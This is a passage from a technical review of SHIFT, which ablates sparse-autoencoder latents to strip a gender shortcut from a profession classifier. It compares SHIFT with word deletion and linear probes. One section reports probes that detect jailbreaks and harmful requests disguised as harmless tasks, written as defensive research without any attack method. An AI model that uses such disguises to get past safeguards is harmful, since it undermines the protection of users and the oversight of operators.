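Pythia has one SAE for its word embeddings and three for each layer. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, which makes more than half a million in total. That is too many to read by hand, so the second step is to look for the few that matter for this classifier.

The quantity of interest is the change in the classifier's loss when a latent's strength *a* is set to zero:

$$\text{IE}(m; a; x) = m(x \mid \text{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

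IE is the indirect effect, *x* is a biography, and *m* is the loss, which is the negative log of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A large positive IE means the classifier does worse on this biography without the latent.

Calculating this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent. Attribution patching is a shortcut that assumes the loss changes in a straight line as the latent's strength falls to zero. The estimate is then the slope of the loss at the current strength, multiplied by the distance to zero:

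$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = -a \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the slopes at once, but the loss often isn't a straight line. Suppose that in a nurse's biography "female pronouns" has strength 3, that each unit adds 2 to the score for "nurse", and that nothing else in the text affects the score (these numbers are invented). The score is 6, the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 99.8%, and the loss is 0.002. Removing the latent lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 50%, and raises the loss to 0.69, so the true effect is 0.69. Attribution patching estimates only 0.015, because the loss curve is almost flat at a score of 6.

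Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope at *N* points between zero and the current strength:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = -a \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{(k/N)\,a}$$

With *N* = 10, the value Marks and colleagues used, the estimate in the example is 0.85, which is too high but much closer to the exact effect than 0.015. When they compared both methods with exact effects on a grammar task, attribution patching was accurate for most of Pythia but gave estimates that were too low in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients was clearly better. Integrated gradients takes more compute because latents in different layers need separate passes.

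Marks and colleagues summed each latent's estimated effects over all the words in a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the latents whose average exceeded a threshold in absolute value. This left 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

The calculation is much simpler with a single SAE at the layer that the probe reads. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, which turns SHIFT into an automated score for SAEs, use

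$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}})$$

where *d* is the latent's direction, *P* holds the probe's weights, and the two averages are the latent's mean strength in each class. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8) for "female pronouns" and the probe weights −1 and 3 from the earlier toy example. Their product is 1.8. If the latent's average strength is 2.5 for nurses and 0.5 for professors, its score is 1.8 × 2 = 3.6. A latent that is equally strong in both classes scores zero, however much weight the probe gives to its direction. Karvonen and colleagues found that one SAE of a newer design was enough for good results, so SHIFT doesn't always need SAEs throughout the network.

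### Judging and ablating them

Marks and colleagues inspected each latent on the list using Neuronpedia, a website that shows which passages activate a latent most strongly and which words the latent makes the model more likely to produce. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They marked 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents as irrelevant to profession.

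Marks and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, to rate from 0 to 100 how interpretable these latents were. The 30 Pythia latents with the largest effects on this task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen latents. On Gemma, some influential latents respond mainly to the marker that opens every text. Nobody could interpret those, so Marks and colleagues left them out of both the judging and the ablation.

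Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works even if nobody knows the cue in advance, since the person reading the list would notice it there. That is plausible, because most latents on both lists had to do with something other than profession. But the experiment doesn't test this claim, because they had built the dataset around gender and knew what they were looking for.

The ablation sets the marked latents to zero at every word and keeps the SAE's error term. Ablating latents in an early layer also changes what later layers compute. Finally, Marks and colleagues retrained only the head, using the ablated model's activations on the ambiguous set.

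### What they compared it with

The main alternative tested in the experiment is concept bottleneck probing, which Marks and colleagues adapted from a method for medical images. It requires a person to list the relevant concepts beforehand, and Marks and colleagues chose 20 words, ten for nursing (such as "hospital" and "triage") and ten for academic life (such as "tenure" and "dissertation"). They took the model's activation for each word and subtracted the average of all 20. They then computed each biography's cosine similarity to each word and trained a linear probe on those 20 numbers using the ambiguous set. Gender isn't on the list, so the probe can use it only if the similarities depend on it, for instance because the model represents "nurse" as somewhat female.

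There are also four reference points. Random ablation removes the same number of latents, chosen at random. The feature skyline uses the balanced set, instead of a person, to find the 55 or 43 latents on the list that contribute most to predicting gender, then ablates them. The neuron skyline does the same with individual neurons, setting each to its mean. Both skylines use labels that SHIFT doesn't have. The oracle, as before, is a classifier trained on the balanced set.

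All the figures below are percentages on the balanced set. A gender score of 50% means that the predictions are unrelated to gender.

| Method | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 18.2 | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 |
| Random ablation | 24.4 | 18.0 | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
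| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Feature skyline | 62.9 | 56.7 | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 41.5 | 5.6 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 |
| Oracle | 91.9 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

With retraining, SHIFT comes within three points of the oracle's worst-group accuracy on Pythia and nearly matches it on Gemma, even though it used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

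### Why SHIFT needs retraining on Gemma

Marks and colleagues tested only Pythia in their 2024 preprint. On Pythia, SHIFT scores 76.0% on the worst group even without retraining, compared with 67.7% for concept bottleneck probing. On Gemma, it scores only 50.0%, compared with 86.7% for concept bottleneck probing. Its gender score on Gemma is close to 50%, so the ablation did remove the classifier's dependence on gender, and the low worst-group score has another cause.

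The table suggests that the classifier's cut-off is in the wrong place. The four groups are equal in size, so the profession and gender scores imply an average accuracy of 74.5% for the two unfamiliar groups, female professors and male nurses, and 77.5% for the two familiar ones, male professors and female nurses. The worst group, at 50.0%, must be unfamiliar, because if it were familiar, the other familiar group would have to score 105%. The other unfamiliar group must therefore score about 99%. A classifier that is right about nearly all male nurses but only half of female professors, or the reverse, is assigning far too many people to one profession.

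Marks and colleagues trained the classifier's head on activations that included the 43 latents, so its constant fit the scores those activations produced. Setting those latents to zero shifts every score, and the constant no longer fits. Retraining the head chooses new weights and a new constant, which raises worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 92.9%. Marks and colleagues don't say whether changing only the constant would have been enough.

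It also means that comparing SHIFT without retraining (50.0%) to the concept bottleneck probe (86.7%) on Gemma is unfair. The probe learned its weights and constant from the same 20 numbers it uses at test time, whereas SHIFT without retraining uses a head fitted to different inputs. It is fairer to compare the probe to SHIFT with retraining, which scores 92.9% against 86.7% on Gemma and 89.0% against 67.7% on Pythia.

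### Why retraining does not restore the bias

More training on the ambiguous set helps, even though training on this set caused the problem. Gender still agrees with every label, but the head now receives activations in which gender is hard to detect.

Suppose, for example, that one number in the activation tracks gender and differs by 4 between the average nurse and the average professor, while another tracks profession and differs by 2. Plain gradient descent, starting from zero, first gives each number a weight proportional to its difference. Gender's contribution to the score is then proportional to 4 × 4 = 16, and profession's to 2 × 2 = 4. For a female professor, the two contributions have opposite signs and gender's is larger, so the classifier gets her profession wrong. If ablation reduces the gender difference to 0.4 and the labels stay the same, the contributions become 0.16 and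 4, and the classifier gets her profession right.

The first of the argument's two conditions is that the ablation removed most of the gender information. If a lot remained, the new head could learn to use it. A trace seems to remain. Judging from the accuracies, the retrained Gemma classifier is 4.8 points better on the familiar groups than on the unfamiliar ones, compared with 3.0 points before retraining and 1.2 for the oracle. On Pythia, though, retraining narrowed this gap from 8 points to 4.

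Second, the rest of the network must stay fixed. Marks and colleagues retrained only the head, which can only reweight the activations it receives. The biographies still contain pronouns, so a fully retrained language model could have learned to represent gender in a new way that the ablation doesn't cover.

### How much the reference points prove

Ablating random latents changed almost nothing. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing the right latents is essential, but the test is fairly weak. Fewer than one in a hundred latents in Pythia's SAEs is active at any given word, so nearly all of 55 latents drawn at random from the whole dictionary would already have been at zero. Ablating 55 random latents that are often active on biographies would have been more informative.

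The feature skyline is meant to show how good the human judgements were. SHIFT without retraining matches the skyline's profession accuracy on Pythia and falls 4.8 points short on Gemma, and Marks and colleagues conclude that the person picked the best latents or close to it. But any two selections of 55 latents from a list of 67 share at least 43, and any two selections of 43 from 46 share at least 40, so similar scores were likely whoever did the picking. The experiment would have been a stronger test of human judgement if the list had contained more latents worth keeping.

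SHIFT also appears to beat the feature skyline on Pythia's worst group, by 76.0% to 62.9%, but the 62.9% figure is doubtful. With four equal groups, the skyline's other two scores imply that no group's accuracy can be below about 68%, so at least one of the skyline's three scores is wrong or comes from a different run. Marks and colleagues give a single figure for each method, without error bars, so small differences elsewhere in the table are unreliable too.

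### Why ablating neurons fails

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons in place of latents, but gave up because they couldn't tell what the neurons did. One neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word in a sentence with capital letters or numbers. Nobody can say whether such a neuron has more to do with gender or with profession. The volunteers gave the 30 most influential neurons an average rating of 36.0, compared with 81.5 for the latents.

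The neuron skyline avoids this problem by using labels, but it still performs poorly. It raised worst-group accuracy to only 41.5% on Pythia and lowered it from 18.2% to 5.6% on Gemma. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help predict profession, so removing them damages both predictions.

A second reason may be that the model's computation seems to be spread across many more neurons than latents. In the paper's grammar tests, about 500 latents and error terms accounted for most of Gemma's performance, whereas explaining half of it took around 50,000 neurons. Removing equal numbers of neurons and latents therefore isn't an equal intervention. Ablating 43 neurons in Gemma had little effect on the classifier's use of gender, leaving the gender score at 84.3%, slightly higher than before. Ablating more neurons might have removed more of the cue,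 though probably with a larger drop in the profession score. The table also doesn't include the neuron skyline with a retrained head, and retraining made a large difference to SHIFT on Gemma.

Neurons are still impractical for someone who has only the ambiguous set. Without labels, that person would have to interpret the neurons, and most of them can't be interpreted.

### Results on a larger model

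Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran SHIFT again on Gemma-2-2B and extended it to Gemma-2-9B. They also tested CircuitLasso, which ranks latents using less compute. It trains a linear classifier on the SAE latents at a single layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A person then reads the latents with the largest weights and zeroes those related to gender. The classifier's only inputs are the latents, so gender information in the SAE's error term can't affect it.

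These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Yin and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Yin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 18.2 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 86.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 50.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 92.9 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | – | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | – | 92.9 | 91.5 |
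| Oracle | 93.1 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

SHIFT again needed retraining on both Gemma-2 models. With retraining, it beat concept bottleneck probing by 21.3 points on Pythia and by about 6 points on Gemma-2-2B, but trailed it by 1.2 points on Gemma-2-9B. The simplest explanation is that larger models represent words like "tenure" and "triage" well enough that 20 similarities to such words can identify a person's profession, which leaves SHIFT little room to do better. Someone with a large model and a clear idea of the relevant concepts could do without SAEs on this task.

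CircuitLasso did about as well as SHIFT throughout, so the repair doesn't seem to depend on SHIFT's more elaborate causal ranking. On Gemma-2-9B, Yin and colleagues needed 125 seconds of computing for CircuitLasso with retraining, compared with 1,056 seconds for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to read the latents, 59 for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT, which is probably longer than the computing time.

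The quality of the dictionary may matter more than the ranking. A general-purpose SAE can miss concepts that are rare in ordinary text but common in biographies, so Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, trained the SAEs further on more relevant text. They used five biographies to retrieve 8 million words and word fragments of related text from Pythia's training data. They report a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy from using these specialised SAEs to remove gender. However, they chose the latents with the feature skyline, and set the number to remove by accuracy on development data. They therefore tested how well the SAEs separate gender from profession when labels guide the choice, which is an easier problem than the one SHIFT is meant to solve.

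### The missing rivals

Neither Marks and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues ran group DRO or JTT. Marks and colleagues cite both as methods that need labelled examples in which the cue and the label disagree. The ambiguous set has none, which is a fair reason to leave both methods out of this test. But the 92.9% on Gemma can't be compared with the group DRO scores on Waterbirds or CelebA, because those scores come from different data and from training sets that do contain such examples. The closest result in the table to a conventional repair is the oracle, which shows what ordinary training achieves on a balanced set.

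Another baseline could have been trained on the ambiguous set. Anyone who suspects gender is the cue can delete "she", "he" and "Mrs" from the biographies before training, without using an SAE. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* found that on Pythia this works about as well as removing SAE features.

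## Does deleting words work as well as deleting features?

Tim Hua, who ran that word-deletion test in 2025, argued that the biographies task is too easy to show how useful SHIFT is. An SAE that had learned only latents for particular words could pass it.

Ten of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia can depend only on which word is present, so ablating them amounts to editing the vocabulary. These latents come from the SAE on the embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a language model first assigns to each word or fragment of a word. "She" gets the same embedding in every text, and only the later layers mix in the words around it. Ablating the ten latents therefore removes the same part of the embedding from every "she" in every biography.

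Hua ablated those ten alone and then the other 45 alone, leaving the classification head as it was:

| Latents ablated | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 10 at the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 in later layers | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

Ablating the ten embedding latents gives 93% of the worst-group improvement from ablating all 55, and ablating the 45 later ones gives 66%. These shares add up to 159%, so the two sets must remove much of the same information. This makes sense because the later layers compute gender largely from the embeddings. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar overlap in 2024, with 86% accuracy from ablating at the embedding, 84% from ablating in the later layers and 88% from both.

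### Deleting the words themselves

If ablation mostly edits words, one could edit the words directly. Hua deleted a short list of words (pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles) from the biographies, then trained a new linear probe on the ambiguous set. At Pythia's layer 1, this probe reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group. SHIFT with retraining, which also fits a new head, scored about the same (93.1% and 89.0%), but it needed 16 SAEs and a person to read 67 latents.

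Whether word deletion matches SHIFT depends on the layer, though. Marks and colleagues put their classifier at layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT. Hua gives no reason for using layer 1. Someone with only the ambiguous set might not have picked it, since Marks and colleagues chose layer 4 based on accuracy on held-out ambiguous data.

It is unclear why deletion does worse at layer 4. Hua's list leaves in first names and phrases such as "mother of two", and the deeper layers may combine these hints into a clearer representation of gender. An easy check would be to repeat the layer-4 test with first names deleted too, as in the "scrubbed" biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues.

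Scrubbed biographies still contain a fair amount of information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed biographies in 21 occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each. A classifier that used only which words appeared was right 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network was right 68.2% of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought deleting every word that correlates with gender would not be feasible because there are so many. On the full task of predicting which of 28 occupations a person had, scrubbing narrowed the gaps between men's and women's chances of being classified correctly, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gaps stayed very large in some occupations.

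This doesn't contradict Hua's result. Word deletion only has to weaken the cue until the evidence about profession outweighs it, and nurses' biographies contain plenty of that evidence. *What's in a Name?* (2019) found that a repair needing no gender or race labels had even less effect on scrubbed biographies than on the originals, probably because scrubbing had already removed most of the information. But the repair had little effect on the originals either, lowering a typical gender gap only from 0.173 to 0.165, so its smaller effect after scrubbing is only slight evidence that little was left to fix.

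### Why single words are enough

Because the probes average the activations over all the words, the score for a biography of *T* words with activations h_1 to h_T is

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w \cdot h_t + b\right)$$

The right-hand side is an average of separate scores, one per word. If the activations are embeddings, a word's score is the same wherever it appears, and word order makes no difference. The probe is then a list of words with a score for each. In later layers, a word's activation also depends on the words before it, but it usually still contains a lot of information about the word itself.

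Suppose "she" scores +6 towards "nurse", "published" scores −4, "university" scores −3, and every other word scores zero (invented numbers). A ten-word biography of a female professor contains "she" twice and "published" and "university" once each. Its average score is (12 − 7)/10 = 0.5, so the probe predicts "nurse". Deleting both pronouns changes the average to −7/8, or about −0.9, so the probe predicts "professor".

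Hua also trained a probe directly on another model's embeddings, because Pythia's worked less well. Training on the ambiguous set with the gendered words deleted gave 92.7% accuracy, compared with 89% for an oracle trained on balanced data with those words left in. Hua notes that this result comes from a single random seed. The repair beat its own oracle by almost four points, which suggests that small differences between these scores mean little. Still, a classifier clearly needs very little of what a language model adds to a list of words to tell professors from nurses.

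### Marks's reply

Samuel Marks, who developed SHIFT with his colleagues, accepted Hua's main point that a simpler method can match SHIFT on this task when given the same resources. He thought the original experiment still showed that retraining after the ablation doesn't bring the bias back. But a method can work as intended without beating the alternatives, and Marks thinks people often underrate how important it is to beat them.

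Even if word deletion happens to suit biographies and fails on other tasks, Marks doubts that SHIFT would keep working on those tasks. SHIFT may have succeeded on biographies because it was essentially deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion does. He saw only "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally, from experiments on Pythia and the larger Gemma-2-2B that left out embedding latents.

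Karvonen and colleagues got the best Pythia result from a single SAE of a newer design at layer 4. Ablating its gender latents gave 90% accuracy, compared with 88% for all 16 older SAEs together. So SHIFT can work without the embedding. But ablating deeper in the network doesn't rule out single-word detectors, because a latent at layer 4 can still be one.

Some latents that seem to represent something more abstract are word detectors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took the 100 latents that looked most like "reasoning" latents in each of several set-ups and injected particular tokens into text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active from the tokens alone. Gender latents may behave differently, so those percentages can't be applied to SHIFT. But one could run the same test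 on SHIFT by inserting "she" into passages that have nothing to do with women and counting how many of the 45 later latents become active.

A latent that only detects words, such as the one for female-related words, can still cover more of them than a person would think to list. This is convenient, though a longer word list might work as well.

Hua expected the criticism to apply to Gemma as well, but tested word deletion only on Pythia and on the unnamed model's embeddings, so there is no word-deletion result to compare with feature deletion on Gemma.

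### Finding a cue that nobody has named

Marks also returned to the claim that SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, and called this a minor advantage over word deletion. A person has to know about a cue before deleting its words.

This is true of Hua's baseline, but a slightly better baseline would avoid the problem. Every nurse in the ambiguous set is a woman, so a ranking of the words that best separate nurses from professors would surely have "she" and "her" near the top. A person could read that list and cross out the irrelevant words, much as in SHIFT, without training an SAE.

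*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a more flexible version of this search. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps only the patterns that statistical tests link to a particular label in two separate parts of the data. It then edits each pattern out of some texts, keeping their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's predictions change.

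They tried it on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which the task is to spot toxic ones and mentions of demographic identities are the cue. Its ten patterns included words for six of the eight identities that the dataset's annotations cover. The ten single words most associated with the labels were all insults and covered none of the eight. Ravuru and Srivastava then used each set of patterns to define groups and retrained the last layer of BERT, an older language model, on balanced data:

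| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Single words | 64.8% |
| Single words that passed the statistical tests | 68.2% |
| UNMASK's patterns | 71.8% |

The order flipped with another repair, which trains the classifier alongside a model that uses only the cue. Single words gave 69.3% and UNMASK's patterns 66.0%. UNMASK's richer search therefore finds more relevant cues but doesn't always lead to a better classifier.

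UNMASK couldn't replace SHIFT on the ambiguous set, because its repair needs examples of every combination of pattern and label. It also misses any cue that can't be written as a line of code, and Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples. An SAE might have latents for such cues, and a person might recognise them. Gender in biographies is a poor test of whether an SAE would help in those cases, because anyone can find it by counting words.

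### What task would separate the two?

Word deletion fails when no particular words carry the spurious cue, or when the words that carry it are also needed for the task. Both kinds of cue occur in MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

One such cue is word overlap. Classifiers learn to answer that the second sentence follows from the first when the two share most of their words. "The nurse thanked the professor" and "The professor thanked the nurse" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. No word can be deleted to remove the cue while leaving the task intact. On HANS, a test set built to catch classifiers that rely on overlap, Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinarily trained BERT scored 52.4%, and their best repair raised this to only 65.0%.

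Negation is the other kind of cue. The odds that a pair of sentences is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears, so a classifier can use the word as a shortcut. But deleting it reverses the meaning of the sentence, which the classifier is supposed to understand. SHIFT might do better on both cues, but only if the SAE has one latent for word overlap between the sentences and can separate "never" as a shortcut from "never" as part of the meaning, and neither is guaranteed.

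In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), ablating selected SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B reduced stereotyped associations while the model could still recognise the demographics that names suggest. Deleting the names would have made that recognition impossible. This suggests that ablation can be more selective than word deletion, although the experiment tested a language model's associations and not a classifier trained on an ambiguous set.

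Marks suggested using Amazon reviews. Karvonen and colleagues had already run an automated SHIFT on them with Gemma-2-2B, using product category as the label and the reviewer's sentiment as the cue. One task was to distinguish book reviews from CD and vinyl reviews. Sentiment is much harder than gender to remove by deleting words. For example, "It stopped working after a week" is plainly a complaint, but few lists of negative words would catch it.

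Ravuru and Srivastava's results on film reviews show that a word list might achieve little. They found ten word patterns strongly associated with sentiment in each of two datasets and could test 13 of the 20. When they edited out a pattern but kept the reviewer's opinion, BERT's probability for the associated sentiment fell by less than one percentage point on average. BERT could evidently predict the sentiment from the rest of the review. Plain deletion would do more damage than these edits because it doesn't put another phrase in the gap, but it would still miss every phrase that isn't on the list.

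Karvonen and colleagues don't report a word-deletion result for the Amazon task. As of December 2026, no published study seems to compare word deletion with SAE ablation on Amazon reviews or any dataset other than *Bias in Bios*. A fair comparison would use the same layer for both methods, retrain after each, and give both the same information about the cue.

They should also try keeping only the words that bear on the task. A classifier restricted to words like "chapter", "author", "album" and "songs" could probably tell books from CDs while ignoring most of the sentiment, so a word list might work better than SHIFT even here. Hua's own suggestions are harder to handle with a word list. One is to use SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception by a language model. Another is to remove the features that favour flattery over correctness from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers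 during training and cannot identify the correct ones from a short list of words.

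## Do sparse-autoencoder features beat a simple probe?

When a list of words can't capture a concept, as with deception or flattery, the obvious alternative to SAE latents is a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations. If the probe is the classifier itself, the question is whether it handles poor or misleading data better than a classifier built on latents. Researchers can also train a probe to detect the spurious cue and then erase the direction it finds, much as SHIFT ablates latents.

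### Probes on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAE latents to help most when the training data are poor. If an SAE already has a latent for the right concept, a probe should need only a few examples to find it. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text.

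Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The five methods tried on the raw activations were ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

They scored every probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For most conditions, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and measured how much the test AUC changed when SAE probes were added to the options. In two conditions the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

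| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | With and without SAE probes as an option | Picked on 14 of 113 tasks; slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Same | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | Same | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% flipped | Direct | No average gain |
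| Shifted inputs | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Direct | Often worse |

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text, through a learned weighted average over all the tokens. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found the SAEBench score based on these 113 datasets the most reliable of those it audited.

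Of these conditions, the shifted inputs most resemble a spurious cue. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tried something close to an automated SHIFT. One language model described the top eight latents for a task, and another ranked them by relevance, with instructions to put spurious ones last. Using only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but pruning did not help on a third. These gains were much smaller than the losses the shift caused.

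The ranking was also imperfect. For "living room", the model ranked last a latent described as laboratory equipment, yet on the French texts that latent did slightly better than the others (0.648, against 0.640 for the living-room latent). Either the description was wrong or the test texts were unusual in some way. SHIFT relies on the same kind of judgement, so a misleading description could lead a person to remove a useful latent or keep a harmful one.

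One objection is that Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there. A concept might have a clean latent at another layer, and a probe on raw activations can make up for a bad layer by combining many weak signals. Replying to this objection below the post that summarises the paper, a commenter agreed that the choice somewhat favours the baselines but doubted that it made a big difference.

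Newer SAEs don't seem to change the result much either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Later designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on the more practical task of detecting users who ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, instructions meant to get past a model's safeguards. Others contained harmful text inside a harmless request, such as a request to count the text's words. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data.

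The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted test. No single latent fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on a test with similar prompts, but did worse on the shifted test. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, without the error term, to see whether the SAE was discarding useful information. These probes scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on similar prompts, and 0.048 lower on shifted ones. The error term therefore contains information that matters mainly when the inputs change. SHIFT keeps the error term, but CircuitLasso's classifier does not.

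Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few latents to ignore spurious patterns. In hindsight, they pointed out that an SAE may represent a spurious pattern just as well as a real one, so restricting a probe to latents doesn't steer it toward the real one. In SHIFT, a person reads the list of latents and judges which ones are spurious.

This test could not have shown much of an advantage for SAEs, because the linear probe left almost no room for improvement. Still, its results, together with the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues and others, led the team to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. They wrote that SAEs were still useful for some tasks, but that the field had probably over-invested in them.

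### Finding flaws in the data

Both groups did find SAEs useful for spotting problems in their datasets. At DeepMind, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes above, so the linear probe's 0.999 is partly due to the SAE.

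Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single latent that mostly responded to punctuation scored an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent led them to sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset labels as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Some of those disagreements may be the models' mistakes, since native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

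Ordinary probes could find these flaws too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. The grammar probe also picked out mislabelled sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate on them, presumably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) wrote in a post about the paper, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that using the SAE was much easier in practice because Neuronpedia already shows what each latent responds to. They also thought their baseline would miss a cue that was only the second or third most important feature, since one probe gives one ranking of texts. A list of latents can show several cues separately. A commenter added that even an ideal SAE might lose these probing comparisons and still be valuable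 to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

This is the strongest argument for using SAEs on spurious cues, but it rests on a few anecdotes. Kantamneni and Engels suggested a benchmark that would give people a short time to investigate a model or dataset, which would test the argument directly.

### Labels for choosing a latent

Defenders of SAEs also point out that training one requires no labels, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of every concept. But someone still has to find the right latent among thousands. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that matters. The researchers took 500 concepts at each of four layers from the published descriptions of SAE latents, had a language model write texts with and without each concept, and tested how well various methods detected it. Each supervised method got 144 examples per concept.

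| Method | Average AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts, with no activations | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 |

Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the problem was a poor choice of latent. Wu and colleagues say the latents' descriptions, which language models wrote, often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But anyone with enough labels to choose a latent well could train a probe on those labels and do slightly better. The word counts did about as well as the best latent, partly because language models tend to use predictable words when they write texts to express a concept.

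Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs on its other task, making a model write about a concept by strengthening a latent. They matched latents with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. These latents did almost as well as the benchmark's reference score for fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting the model. They kept only the 50 best matches from each site, so their result shows that an SAE has some very good latents, but not that it has one for a particular cue that needs removing.

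SHIFT needs fewer labels than these methods, because a person's reading takes the place of labels for the cue.

### Would random directions do as well?

With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far this explains the usual scores. They trained normal SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, along with others whose latents had random directions that training couldn't change, or could change only a little. The versions with limited freedom came close to the normal SAEs on three standard measures:

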